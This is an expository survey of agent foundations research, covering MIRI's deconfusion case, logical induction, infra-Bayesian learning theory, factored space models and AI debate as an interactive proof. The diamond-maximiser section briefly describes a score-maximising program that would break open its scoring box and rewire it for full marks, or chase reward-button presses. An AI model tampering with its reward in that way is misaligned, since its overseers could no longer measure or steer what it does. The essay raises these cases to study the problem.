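Soares thinks that talk of "optimization" and of "aiming" an AI system is in a similar state today. He gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue, which nobody needs to worry will take over the world, even on an enormous computer, because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but that is hard to define. It can't mean that the system considers the true laws of physics, since early humans reasoned well about the world without suspecting that such laws existed. It might mean that the system has a small internal model of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits is a model of reality and a chessboard is not. Soares has no explanation, and concludes that he cannot yet name this part of the alignment problem precisely.

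Soares doubts that practical experience will clear up the confusion in time. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error alone, selecting for reproductive success, yet humans now use birth control. Engineers could also build powerful AI by trial and error, and then find that it pursues something other than what they trained it for. Soares also expects that some confusions can be resolved only after others, which would make it hard to catch up later by hiring more people.

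By this standard, a theory can succeed without anyone using it. Soares says that logical induction has no practical relevance for machine learning researchers and that nobody meant it to have any. He values it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. But deconfusion is hard to check. The most direct evidence of it is that people who used to feel confused no longer do, which is harder to measure than an algorithm's speed.

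### Rockets and cannonballs

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2018) makes a similar case through a fictional dialogue. The dialogue is set in a world where people build aircraft and talk of flying to the Moon, but have neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics and believe that the Sun circles the Earth. Alfonso thinks a pilot can point a craft at the Moon and steer. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, expects the craft to miss because nobody can describe even a simplified path that ends at the Moon.

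Beth's institute works on an easier question, which is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she thinks anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. She chose cannons because gunners have had good mathematics for them since the sixteenth century, so even in this fable the inventor starts from an established formalism.

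The gunners' mathematics fails at high speeds because it assumes flat ground and so gives every shot a landing point. For a cannon that fires at 7.9 kilometres a second, it puts the furthest landing point about 6,400 kilometres away. But on a round Earth, a ball fired horizontally at that speed never lands, because it drops only as fast as the ground curves away beneath it. To prove this, Beth's institute has to invent calculus, a general way to calculate position from a changing acceleration.

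Beth wants proposals exact enough for someone else to refute. When she explains to designers why a rocket that points at the Moon will miss it, they reply that their own rocket won't do that, and the discussion ends. If a designer commits to a trajectory, a critic can show that it goes wrong and the designer can repair it. Beth does not expect a theorem to guarantee a landing, since real rockets meet wind.

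The dialogue explains the view well but is not evidence for it. Readers know that Alfonso is wrong because they know Newton's laws, but nobody knows whether alignment is missing anything comparable. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient. The analogy also depends heavily on a detail that Yudkowsky mentions only briefly. Alfonso's plan to correct course on the way fails because, as Beth suspects, steering fins stop working at great heights. For AI, his approach is much more reasonable if developers will still be able to notice and correct errors in systems more capable than they are.

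### What unlimited computing power would not solve

Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, explains that MIRI's researchers looked for the concepts they were missing by asking what they still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler. They kept the problems that they could work on mathematically immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that they could not safely leave for a machine to solve later.

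He wants theory as well as tests because of a 2002 experiment. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. If the researchers had tested their designs on a simulated board without radio waves, they would have had no warning that the search could find such a solution.

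The main example in *MIRI's Approach* is the problem of writing a program whose very simple goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the example, the programmer has a Jupiter-sized computer with access to the internet and robotic factories, and doesn't care what the machine takes apart to get the carbon.

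Soares first describes a problem that such a computer could solve. An indestructible box displays a picture with questions about it, then scores the answers. The program that solves this problem treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards hypotheses that contradict its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then searches all courses of action for the one with the highest expected score under the remaining hypotheses. This program is a bounded version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner. It is far too slow to be practical, but in principle it solves any problem that comes with a score.

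The box has to be indestructible because the program is designed only to maximize the score. If the program could open the box and rewire it to give full marks, doing so would probably be its best plan. AIXI also treats the agent as separate from its environment, another assumption MIRI objects to.

The diamond program receives no score, so it has to model the world, predict what would follow from each plan, and count the diamond in each predicted future. The brute-force method cannot count the diamond because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that output the right camera images, and no part of them is labeled "carbon atom". One hypothesis might store the world as a list of atoms and another as a quantum wave function, and a rule that counts diamond in the list would find nothing in the wave function. The program will also learn physics as it runs. If it replaces a model made of atoms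 with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, its goal has to carry over to the new model.

With more computing power, the program could test more hypotheses, but it still couldn't interpret them. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamond. This would restore the score, but the machine would then pursue button presses. Soares concludes that the programmer lacks a solution even in principle. He distinguishes such problems from those where researchers know what to compute and need only a faster method.

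Some readers thought that the assumption of unlimited computing power created the problem. One commenter argued that the puzzle about carbon atoms arises only for a system with a single true model of the world, which AIXI could run but no real system could. A real system would switch as needed between several models at different levels of detail, and would have to link its concept of carbon across them. The commenter expected AI developers to solve that anyway in order to build anything capable. If so, the problem does not meet MIRI's own criterion that ordinary research should be unlikely to address it.

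Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought intelligence might consist of approximations too complex for formal analysis. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s, who relied on many hand-written rules, could have said the same. Judea Pearl and others then formalised probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of ad hoc methods. jacob_cannell answered that they had done so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing hand-written rules almost everywhere else. He named Go programs as one of the remaining exceptions, but within a year AlphaGo, which uses neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best players.

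The later history of AI therefore supports jacob_cannell's account of where capability comes from, but it doesn't settle the diamond question. Soares asked whether a programmer from the future could explain how a system models the world, or would only say that it was a big neural network trained for a long time. A programmer who gave the second answer still wouldn't know where in the network to look for diamond.

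### The argument from neglect

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess several of MIRI's papers, and one reviewer wrote that the authors had no real computer science sensibilities. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that fit established methods badly, and described its best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Researchers with standard training tend to pass over such questions, so some that look deep may turn out to be fairly easy.

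One of his examples was Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. It is a strange tool for game theory, but it helped show that programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Another was causal graphs, which are a strange way to represent links that are not causal, such as the link between two copies of a program that give the same output although neither affects the other. MIRI used these graphs to define a decision rule that did better than the two standard rules on certain puzzles.

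In these examples, MIRI applied existing mathematics to unusual questions or in unusual ways, which complicates the idea that it works with new mathematics. Löb's theorem dates from the 1950s, and causal graphs also underlie the work of Everitt and Carey. Soares says that he uses logic because it comes with a large body of theory, and that he would switch to better tools if he had them.

This is a sensible argument about where a small group should work. Soares accepts that machine learning researchers are well placed to fix flaws such as overconfidence in a learning algorithm, so MIRI would add little there. But researchers may have neglected an area because they missed something, or because they looked briefly and saw nothing worth having. Neglect makes it more likely that easy results remain, but it isn't a reason to think those results matter for alignment.

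Judging the results by their difficulty won't help either. In a note that Soares appended to his comments, Yudkowsky predicts that the ideas used in safe AI systems will have "very simple cores" of about three paragraphs, and that reviewers will think they could have thought of them themselves.

### Why a digit of pi breaks probability theory

Logical induction is the best test of these arguments because its problem is easy to state. The problem is how to sensibly assign a probability to a claim about a digit of pi that nobody has computed. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote in *Stuff That's Happened* (2016) that this problem had come up repeatedly in the comments on his blog.

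Most people would give a probability of about one tenth to the claim that some very distant digit is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the argument for the 87,653rd digit. Let $\phi$ be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then $\phi$ follows from the rules of arithmetic, so in particular "1 + 1 = 2" implies $\phi$. By the laws of probability, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$:

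$$A \Rightarrow B \quad\text{implies}\quad P(A) \le P(B)$$

So $\phi$ must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so $\phi$ has probability 0. The probability cannot be one tenth in either case.

Probabilities that obey these laws are called coherent. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains that a coherent assignment amounts to uncertainty about which of the mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms is the real one. It can therefore express doubt about statements that the axioms leave open. But a provable statement is true in all of these structures, so its probability is 1, no matter how long the proof is.

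AI systems will face this problem constantly, because no computer can work out everything that follows from what it knows. Soares describes the whole task of an AI agent in these terms. Some function maps the agent's next action to how good the resulting universe is, and the agent needs an action that makes the value high. It has no time to compute the function, so it has to guess the value.

Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 proposed relaxing the law that $P(A)$ must not exceed $P(B)$ when $A$ implies $B$, so that it applies only once someone has proved the implication. But these versions leave unspecified what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when people need them.

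By early 2016, MIRI had two partial methods for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. One used logical relations between claims, so the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. The other learned from frequencies, so after seeing enough digits of a number like pi, it gave a later digit the same probability of being 5 as of being 3. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

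### Prices, traders and the no-exploitation condition

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A price of \$0.10 means a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, and $D_n$ is the set proved by day $n$.

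A trader is a strategy for choosing how much of each share to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. Only efficient traders are considered, meaning those whose strategy for day $n$ can be computed in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.05 for digit after digit, while a tenth of the digits really are 7s. A trader who buys 1,000 of these shares pays \$50, and about 100 of them pay out \$1 each. The trader gains about 5 cents a share on average and can keep buying because the digits never end. If the price were 0.20, a trader who sold the shares would gain about 10 cents a share on average. Only prices that settle near 0.10 are safe from both traders.

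Prices also have to be logically consistent. If "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7" each cost 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is certain to receive a dollar, even if nobody has computed the digit.

A reasoner with limited time will sometimes lose bets, so the condition cannot forbid all losses. It forbids exploitation, which Garrabrant and colleagues define as follows. Let $\mathbb{W}$ be any way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Let $\mathbb{W}(\sum_{i \le n} T_i)$ be what a trader's dealings up to day $n$ are worth if that labelling is right. The trader exploits the market if the set

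$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks only a limited amount and can make unlimited gains. The buyer of 7s can meet the first condition by never holding more than ten shares whose digits are still unknown. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

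*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, states the main theorem that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that proves theorems, so the definition can be satisfied. The construction has four steps.

1. List all the efficient traders.
2. Each day, combine more of them into one "supertrader", set up so that it can exploit the market if any of them can.
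3. Find prices at which the supertrader wants neither to buy nor to sell.
4. Use those prices as the day's probabilities. The supertrader then makes no profit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The third step depends on Garrabrant and colleagues' requirement that each trader's orders change continuously with the price. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit, and if it is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and sellers profit. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no price at which trade stops. If the trader's orders change continuously, there must be a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for many sentences at once.

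Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from reasoning of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. For example, a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. They compare this with how ordinary probability theory follows from requiring that no set of bets is certain to take a reasoner's money. Exact definitions can also reveal conflicts between properties that sound reasonable separately, and some of the seventeen cannot all hold together.

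The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no way to select which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so a logical inductor may assign absurd probabilities for any finite number of digits. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield wondered whether the theory had much to do with how mathematicians come to believe a conjecture, which often involves an analogy with something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the paper, replied that a logical inductor will learn from an analogy if an efficient program can list the matching pairs of statements. Another mathematician in the discussion doubted that many real analogies take that form.

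Specialists had known for decades about the question that Garrabrant and colleagues took up. I. J. Good had noticed by 1950 that coherence demands knowledge of every logical consequence, and Hacking had called for a weaker rule about exploitable bets. Prediction markets had already served as a learning method, and Aaronson had argued that computational complexity must be part of any answer. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work. They contributed a definition of exploitation by efficient traders and a proof that a computable reasoner can avoid it. They found a good answer using mostly familiar parts, which supports the argument from neglect insofar as it fits Soares's claim that such answers can lie within reach. How much this answer helps with alignment remains open.

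### Turing, Shannon, Kolmogorov and Maxwell

Advocates of new mathematics often appeal to history. Soares cites Alan Turing on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and James Clerk Maxwell, who found equations for what Michael Faraday had recorded in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, adds Claude Shannon's theory of information. Turing, Kolmogorov, Maxwell and Shannon each made a vague idea exact, but they also borrowed heavily from earlier work, and their contemporaries had ways to check the results.

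| Case | What was missing | What he borrowed | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, 1860s | A mathematical theory of Faraday's fields | Differential equations, analogies with fluids | The predicted waves travel at the speed of light; Heinrich Hertz later produced them |
| Kolmogorov, 1933 | Exact foundations for probability | Measure theory, the general mathematics of length and area | Known theorems follow from a few axioms |
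| Turing, 1936 | A definition of calculation by fixed rules | Cantor's diagonal argument | It matches definitions that others had reached separately, and it answers a question of David Hilbert's |
| Shannon, 1948 | A measure of information | Probability theory, Ralph Hartley's logarithmic measure | Theorems on how much a noisy channel can carry |

Kolmogorov's case supports adapting existing formalisms at least as well as it supports inventing new ones. He imported an established formalism, measure theory, into a field that lacked foundations. None of the four started from nothing, so the history supports adding a missing definition to existing mathematics, which is also what logical induction did.

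Altair thinks success in agent foundations will look like the reception of Turing's and Shannon's work. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about how paradigms form, he predicts that someone will publish a framework and everyone who reads it will think "Oh yeah, they nailed it." By his account, readers found Turing's definition of computation compelling and later proved that the rival definitions were equivalent to it or narrower. He says Shannon's paper immediately deconfused everyone who read it.

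This makes recognition sound easier than it was. The probabilist Joseph Doob, reviewing Shannon's paper in 1949, doubted its mathematical rigour. Readers who were persuaded also had concrete results to judge by, since Turing had answered a question from an established field and Shannon's theorems set limits that engineers could use. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers. Commenters corrected him, pointing out that Turing developed his theory to solve Hilbert's problem in pure mathematics. Agreement among readers is weaker evidence when a theory has not been tested against an established problem or practical use, and Altair concedes in the dialogue that people can feel deconfused when their beliefs make no sense. He also says there that agent foundations has not yet reduced anyone's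 confusion, a more modest assessment than Soares's.

Computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, and a list of successes leaves out the failures. One commenter on Altair's essay argued that people hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful but never about the much larger amount that did not. Another commenter replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few successes, such as Einstein's thought experiments and information theory, may be valuable enough to outweigh many failures. The first commenter answered that such theories survived because scientists later tested them against observations.

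Nobody in the exchange counted failed attempts at formalisation, but some are on record. Soares notes that mathematicians and philosophers who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov. Garrabrant and colleagues judge Hacking's methods for logical uncertainty unsatisfactory, and they cite a proof that no algorithm can even approximate a 2013 proposal. The historical cases show that people can formalise a vague idea before anyone has built the machines it describes, but not how often such attempts succeed or how long they take, which a researcher who expects powerful AI soon needs to know.

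Altair currently sees no use for experiments in his own work, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist and he thinks he already has the information he needs. Critics answered that humans and current AI systems are agents to some degree, so a theory of agency should explain something about them. Altair replied that he constantly asks himself whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will apply his theory once he has one. After a little over three years of work, he thought he might need several more.

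### How the theory might reach practice

Even a successful theory has to affect how someone builds or checks an AI system. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, describe four arguments for how MIRI's kind of research might do so. They find that both advocates and critics often mix up the four.

The most modest argument, *incidental utility*, is that the research may clarify some topics that matter for safety, even if other work would help more. For example, Wei Dai argued that decision theory helps people understand failures that come from flawed decision procedures. The main doubt is that the same knowledge could make AI more capable, leaving less time for safety work. Dai gave this as a reason for giving up his own decision theory research.

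Advocates of the *deconfusion* argument believe that understanding agency better will make problems easier to foresee and fix, even without a finished theory. They also believe that alignment is hopeless without that understanding. Richard Ngo objected that work on machine learning systems can reduce confusion too, and Rohin Shah that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a real system to help.

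Shah's objection depends on a distinction between precise and imprecise theories, which Rice and Manheim try to define exactly. They call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on top of it. Economic theory would be precise if economists could start from individual preferences and work up through markets to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like a useful analogy, which helps with the case at hand but can't be built on. Newton's mechanics is clearly precise in this sense, so Yudkowsky's rocket story leads readers to expect more than deconfusion alone would provide.

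*Precise specification* is the hope of a theory exact enough that designers could use it to build at least one advanced agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Abram Demski of MIRI expects this to become possible at some point. Christiano and Shah doubt that such a theory exists. Christiano's reason is that the details of good reasoning may be messy. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy doubted that the theory would help even if it existed. AIXI is a precise theory of an ideal agent, but engineers do not seem to have been able to apply it to real systems.

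The most ambitious argument is *prediction*, the hope of a theory from which people could work out roughly how any agent will behave, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for this, although some critics seemed to assume that MIRI did. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, does want such a theory and compares it to statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics adds nothing to quantum mechanics in principle, but without it physicists could predict very little of practical interest. The doubts about precise specification also apply here.

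The two ambitious arguments differ in what they require of AI developers. A theory that shows how to build one safe agent helps only if developers use that design, and it comes too late if they have already built powerful systems another way. A theory that predicts how any agent will behave would apply to whatever they built, but it is much harder to find.

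## Positions between the two

Many researchers accept parts of both cases. Some keep an established field's questions and standards of proof, and replace its definitions only where they fail. Others bring in mature mathematics that alignment researchers had not used before, and a few advise waiting before formalising anything.

### Repairing learning theory from within

Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked on AI risk with MIRI's support, wants a mathematical theory of agents, as MIRI does. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that MIRI had tried various models based on proof theory, while she starts from AIXI and the classical theory of reinforcement learning and looks for what they lack. She calls this programme the learning-theoretic agenda.

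In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) compares the purpose of such a theory to that of theory in cryptography. If someone can prove within a mathematical model that an AI design is aligned, they then only have to check the model's assumptions. She thinks this is much safer than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which might hide a mistake.

She then lists where AIXI falls short. It is uncomputable. It can pursue only what it observes, the limitation behind Soares's diamond example. It also does well only on average over all the worlds it considers possible, whereas a real agent lives in one of them. Learning theorists usually ask for a *regret bound* instead. Regret is the difference between what a learner earns and what it could have earned had it known the truth from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks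 towards zero.

Some problems allow no regret bound. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors without knowing which leads permanently to a good place and which to a bad one. Whatever it does, there is a possible world in which it loses out forever. Kosoy thinks the usual definition of a guarantee is at fault and that learning theory would have to revise it.

Elsewhere she is conservative. She keeps the concept of expected utility maximisation, even though some critics object that people do not behave this way. Her main reason is that control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory all build on it. She thinks a theory that fits well with other bodies of knowledge is more likely to be on the right track.

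She does replace *realizability*, the assumption that the agent's list of hypotheses includes an exact description of its environment. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on it, but an agent smaller than its world cannot contain such a description. The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes.

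### A coin whose bias nobody knows

In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave others open. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but has no grounds for preferring any value in that range. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each option by its worst case. A bet that pays 1 on heads is therefore worth

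$$\min_{0.3 \le p \le 0.7} p = 0.3$$

and the agent prefers a sure 0.4. A Bayesian agent would average over the range, and if its average came to 0.5, it would take the bet.

A bet on tails is also worth 0.3. But if the agent tosses its own fair coin to choose a side, it wins half the time whatever the first coin's bias is, so the random choice is worth 0.5, more than the sure 0.4. For a Bayesian agent, randomising never improves on the best single option.

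Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), uses the same kind of valuation to explain the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. People usually value a \$100 bet on either color less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red can explain this, because the values of the two bets on an urn would have to add up to \$100. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 explains it, since each bet on the second urn is then worth \$40.

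Philosophers and statisticians such as Isaac Levi and Peter Walley had already developed these ideas by the early 1990s, in theories of sets of probabilities called imprecise probability. Infra-Bayesianism differs in how the agent learns from evidence. Another urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, shows why such learning is difficult. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent is told only that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is correct.

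Before the draw, the agent can plan what to do if it hears "not yellow". If it plans to bet on black, it wins with any black or yellow ball, and there are exactly 60 of those, so the plan is worth 2/3. If it plans to bet on red, the worst case is that there are no yellow balls, and the plan is worth 1/3, so it should plan to bet on black.

Suppose the agent now hears "not yellow" and applies Bayes' rule separately to each possible mixture. The worst case for black is that the urn contains no black balls, so a bet on black is worth 0. The worst case for red is that it contains 60 black balls, so a bet on red is worth 1/3. The agent therefore switches to red, even though its plan already covered this news.

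Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how infra-Bayesianism prevents this. Each member of the set is a pair: a probability distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$, and a number $b$ called the offset. It values a payoff $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

When the agent rules out some cases, it increases the offset by what it would have won in them. In a mixture with 60 yellow balls, the offset becomes 60/90 and the bet on black adds nothing. In a mixture with no yellow balls, the offset is 0 and the bet on black adds 60/90. Including the offset, betting on black is worth 2/3 either way, so the agent keeps to its plan.

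| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with Bayes' rule applied to each mixture | 0 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", with offsets | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy considers the combination with reinforcement learning theory to be the main novelty. If every set has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule, so the new theory contains the Bayesian one as a special case.

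Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In a test with this kind of uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learning agents.

### Results that learning theorists can read

Kosoy and Appel first presented infra-Bayesianism in long, dense forum posts. A contest later offered \$1,480 for explaining it in the language of game theory. According to *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra bayes*, no entry did exactly that, though a non-technical introduction by David Matolcsi won three quarters of the money.

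Since 2024, Kosoy and her collaborators have put results into the standard form of learning theory. Her thesis, which Shalev-Shwartz supervised, studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the outcome. In the ordinary version, each action $x$ has a fixed distribution of outcomes. In hers, each action has a set of distributions $h^*(x)$, unknown to the learner, and an adversary picks one from the set each time. With reward $r$ and outcome $y$, regret over $T$ rounds is

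$$R_T = T\max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

The first term is what the learner could guarantee itself if it knew the true sets.

One of Kosoy's examples is a system that sets traffic lights. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The system can learn the total without learning to predict the split. Kosoy proves that its regret over $T$ days grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many days brings only about ten times as much regret.

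In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the decision-estimation coefficient, a standard measure of how hard a class of decision problems is to learn. They had to change it to measure the distance between two models in only one direction, because a model that permits many outcomes can reproduce the behavior of one that permits few, but not the reverse. Their bound for the thesis's problem grows in proportion to the dimension of the model class, whereas the thesis's bound grew with the square of the dimension. Their algorithm was not computationally efficient, however.

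*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a special case. In its simplest version, the learner starts by assuming that the adversary has few options and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. It repeats that action many times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the range its assumptions allow, it expands the set of options it assumes the adversary has. Each expansion enlarges the set by at least a constant factor, so the learner cannot expand it often. The learner never needs to learn about options that the adversary doesn't use.

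The improved version achieves regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak show that no learner can achieve much lower regret, because their problem contains an ordinary bandit problem for which others had already proved a matching lower bound. They also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. These papers rename "imprecise" bandits "robust" bandits, using a word that reinforcement learning researchers already use for worst-case methods.

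Worst-case reasoning can still be useful even though almost any action could end in disaster, because the agent assumes the worst only within a hypothesis and can learn which hypotheses hold. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and the coin does stay in that range. This hypothesis and the wider one are then both true. An agent that kept taking the sure 0.4 would lose at least 0.2 a round compared with what the narrower hypothesis guarantees, so a low-regret learner cannot do that for long. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner approaches or exceeds the best guarantee from any true hypothesis.

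A more serious objection is that the guarantees are still far from alignment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which predates the three regret-bound papers, called the general guarantees then available "pretty weak", although its author thought the theory might bring the question closer to an answer. The newer bounds are stronger, but they cover bandits and tasks that restart after each episode, not irreversible choices such as the one between the two doors. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but says it is much harder to tell whether the solution will come in time.

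### Averages in a causal graph

Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, also presented a new formalism to specialists in an established one. In 2021 he published finite factored sets, a way to reason about time and causation without drawing a graph. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) reframes this theory for people who work with causal graphs, starting from a case in which causal graphs fail.

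Let $X$ be a list of measurements, $Y$ their average, and $Z$ the average plus some random noise. Once you know $Y$, $X$ tells you nothing more about $Z$. The same is true of $Y$ once you know $X$, because you can calculate $Y$ from $X$. A causal graph should show both facts through d-separation, Judea Pearl's rule for reading independence off the arrows. The obvious graph, $X \to Y \to Z$, shows only the first. No graph can show both, because under the rules of d-separation they would together imply that $Z$ is independent of $X$ and $Y$ jointly, which is false.

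This matters whenever one description of a system summarises another, as temperature summarises the energies of gas particles. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying their theory to neural networks, where a researcher may want to relate individual neurons to the concepts they jointly represent. They do not attempt this in the paper.

Their models replace the graph with a list of independent factors, such as separate coin tosses. Every variable is a function of these factors, and its *history* is roughly the smallest set of factors that it depends on. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. For example, suppose a variable records whether two coins match. Its history includes both coins, so it overlaps with the history of the first coin. If the second coin is fair, the first coin gives no information about the match, but this independence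 is not structural because it would disappear if the second coin were biased.

In the example with the average, $Y$ is fixed once $X$ is known, so its history given $X$ is empty and cannot overlap with that of $Z$. The theory therefore establishes an independence that the graph does not show. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent if and only if they are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. The classic theorem about d-separation follows as a special case.

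A causal-graph specialist therefore already knows the problem and the resulting theorem, and has to learn only the objects used to get from one to the other. A companion paper, *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), lists the work as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, where such specialists would review it. The restatement leaves out some of what attracted agent foundations researchers to finite factored sets, which they hoped would clarify what time and causation are. A journal reviewer can check the theorem without taking a position on that question.

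### Debate and interactive proofs

Other researchers look for a field that has already solved a problem like theirs. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, asked how people could supervise a system whose work they cannot check themselves. Complexity theorists had studied a similar question since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful, untrusted prover. A good protocol lets the prover convince the verifier of true claims but almost never of false ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as such a protocol, in which two AI systems argue as rival provers and a human judge acts as the verifier.

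In a hypothetical example, a ledger has 1,024 pages. One debater states the total, and the judge has time to add up only one page.

1. The first debater gives a subtotal for each half of the ledger. The judge checks that the two add up to the stated total.
2. The second debater chooses the half that it considers wrong.
3. The first debater splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one page is left.
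4. After ten splits, the judge adds up the remaining page and compares the result with the first debater's figure.

If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false each time, so an honest critic can always lead the judge to a false page. If the total is true, an honest first debater gives correct figures whichever subtotal the critic challenges. A judge who checked one page at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single error.

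Irving, Christiano and Amodei put this in terms of complexity classes. A judge who works in polynomial time and reads one argument can settle questions in NP, whose answers have short proofs. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

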